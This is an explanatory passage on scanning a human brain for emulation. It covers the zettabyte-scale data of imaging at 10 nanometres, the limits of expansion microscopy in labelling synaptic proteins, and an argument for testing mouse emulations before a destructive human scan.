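Scanning a human brain may be harder to pay for than the computer to simulate it. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that images of a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes before compression. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, and they estimate the world's total digital storage in 2025 at about 16 zettabytes. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary light can reveal fine detail, can show both the wiring and where particular proteins are. The best methods distinguish about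 20 proteins, out of well over a thousand kinds found at synapses, and nobody has used them on anything near the size of a human brain.

Each extra round of labelling adds time, cost and data. Labelling 20 proteins might be more than enough if a few variables summarise the chemistry and some visible feature, such as a synapse's size or its number of receptors, reveals their values. But if those values depend on which enzymes are active or which proteins have joined together, the scan would have to record details that present methods cannot map across a whole brain.

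Researchers could work out the rules for synapses once and reuse them in every emulation, with some adjustment for genetic differences. But each person's settings have to come from a scan that destroys the brain, so researchers who later discover that they needed to measure another protein cannot go back and do it. It would therefore make sense to scan and emulate mice first, and test whether the copies keep what the original animals had learned, before choosing which molecules to label in a human brain.
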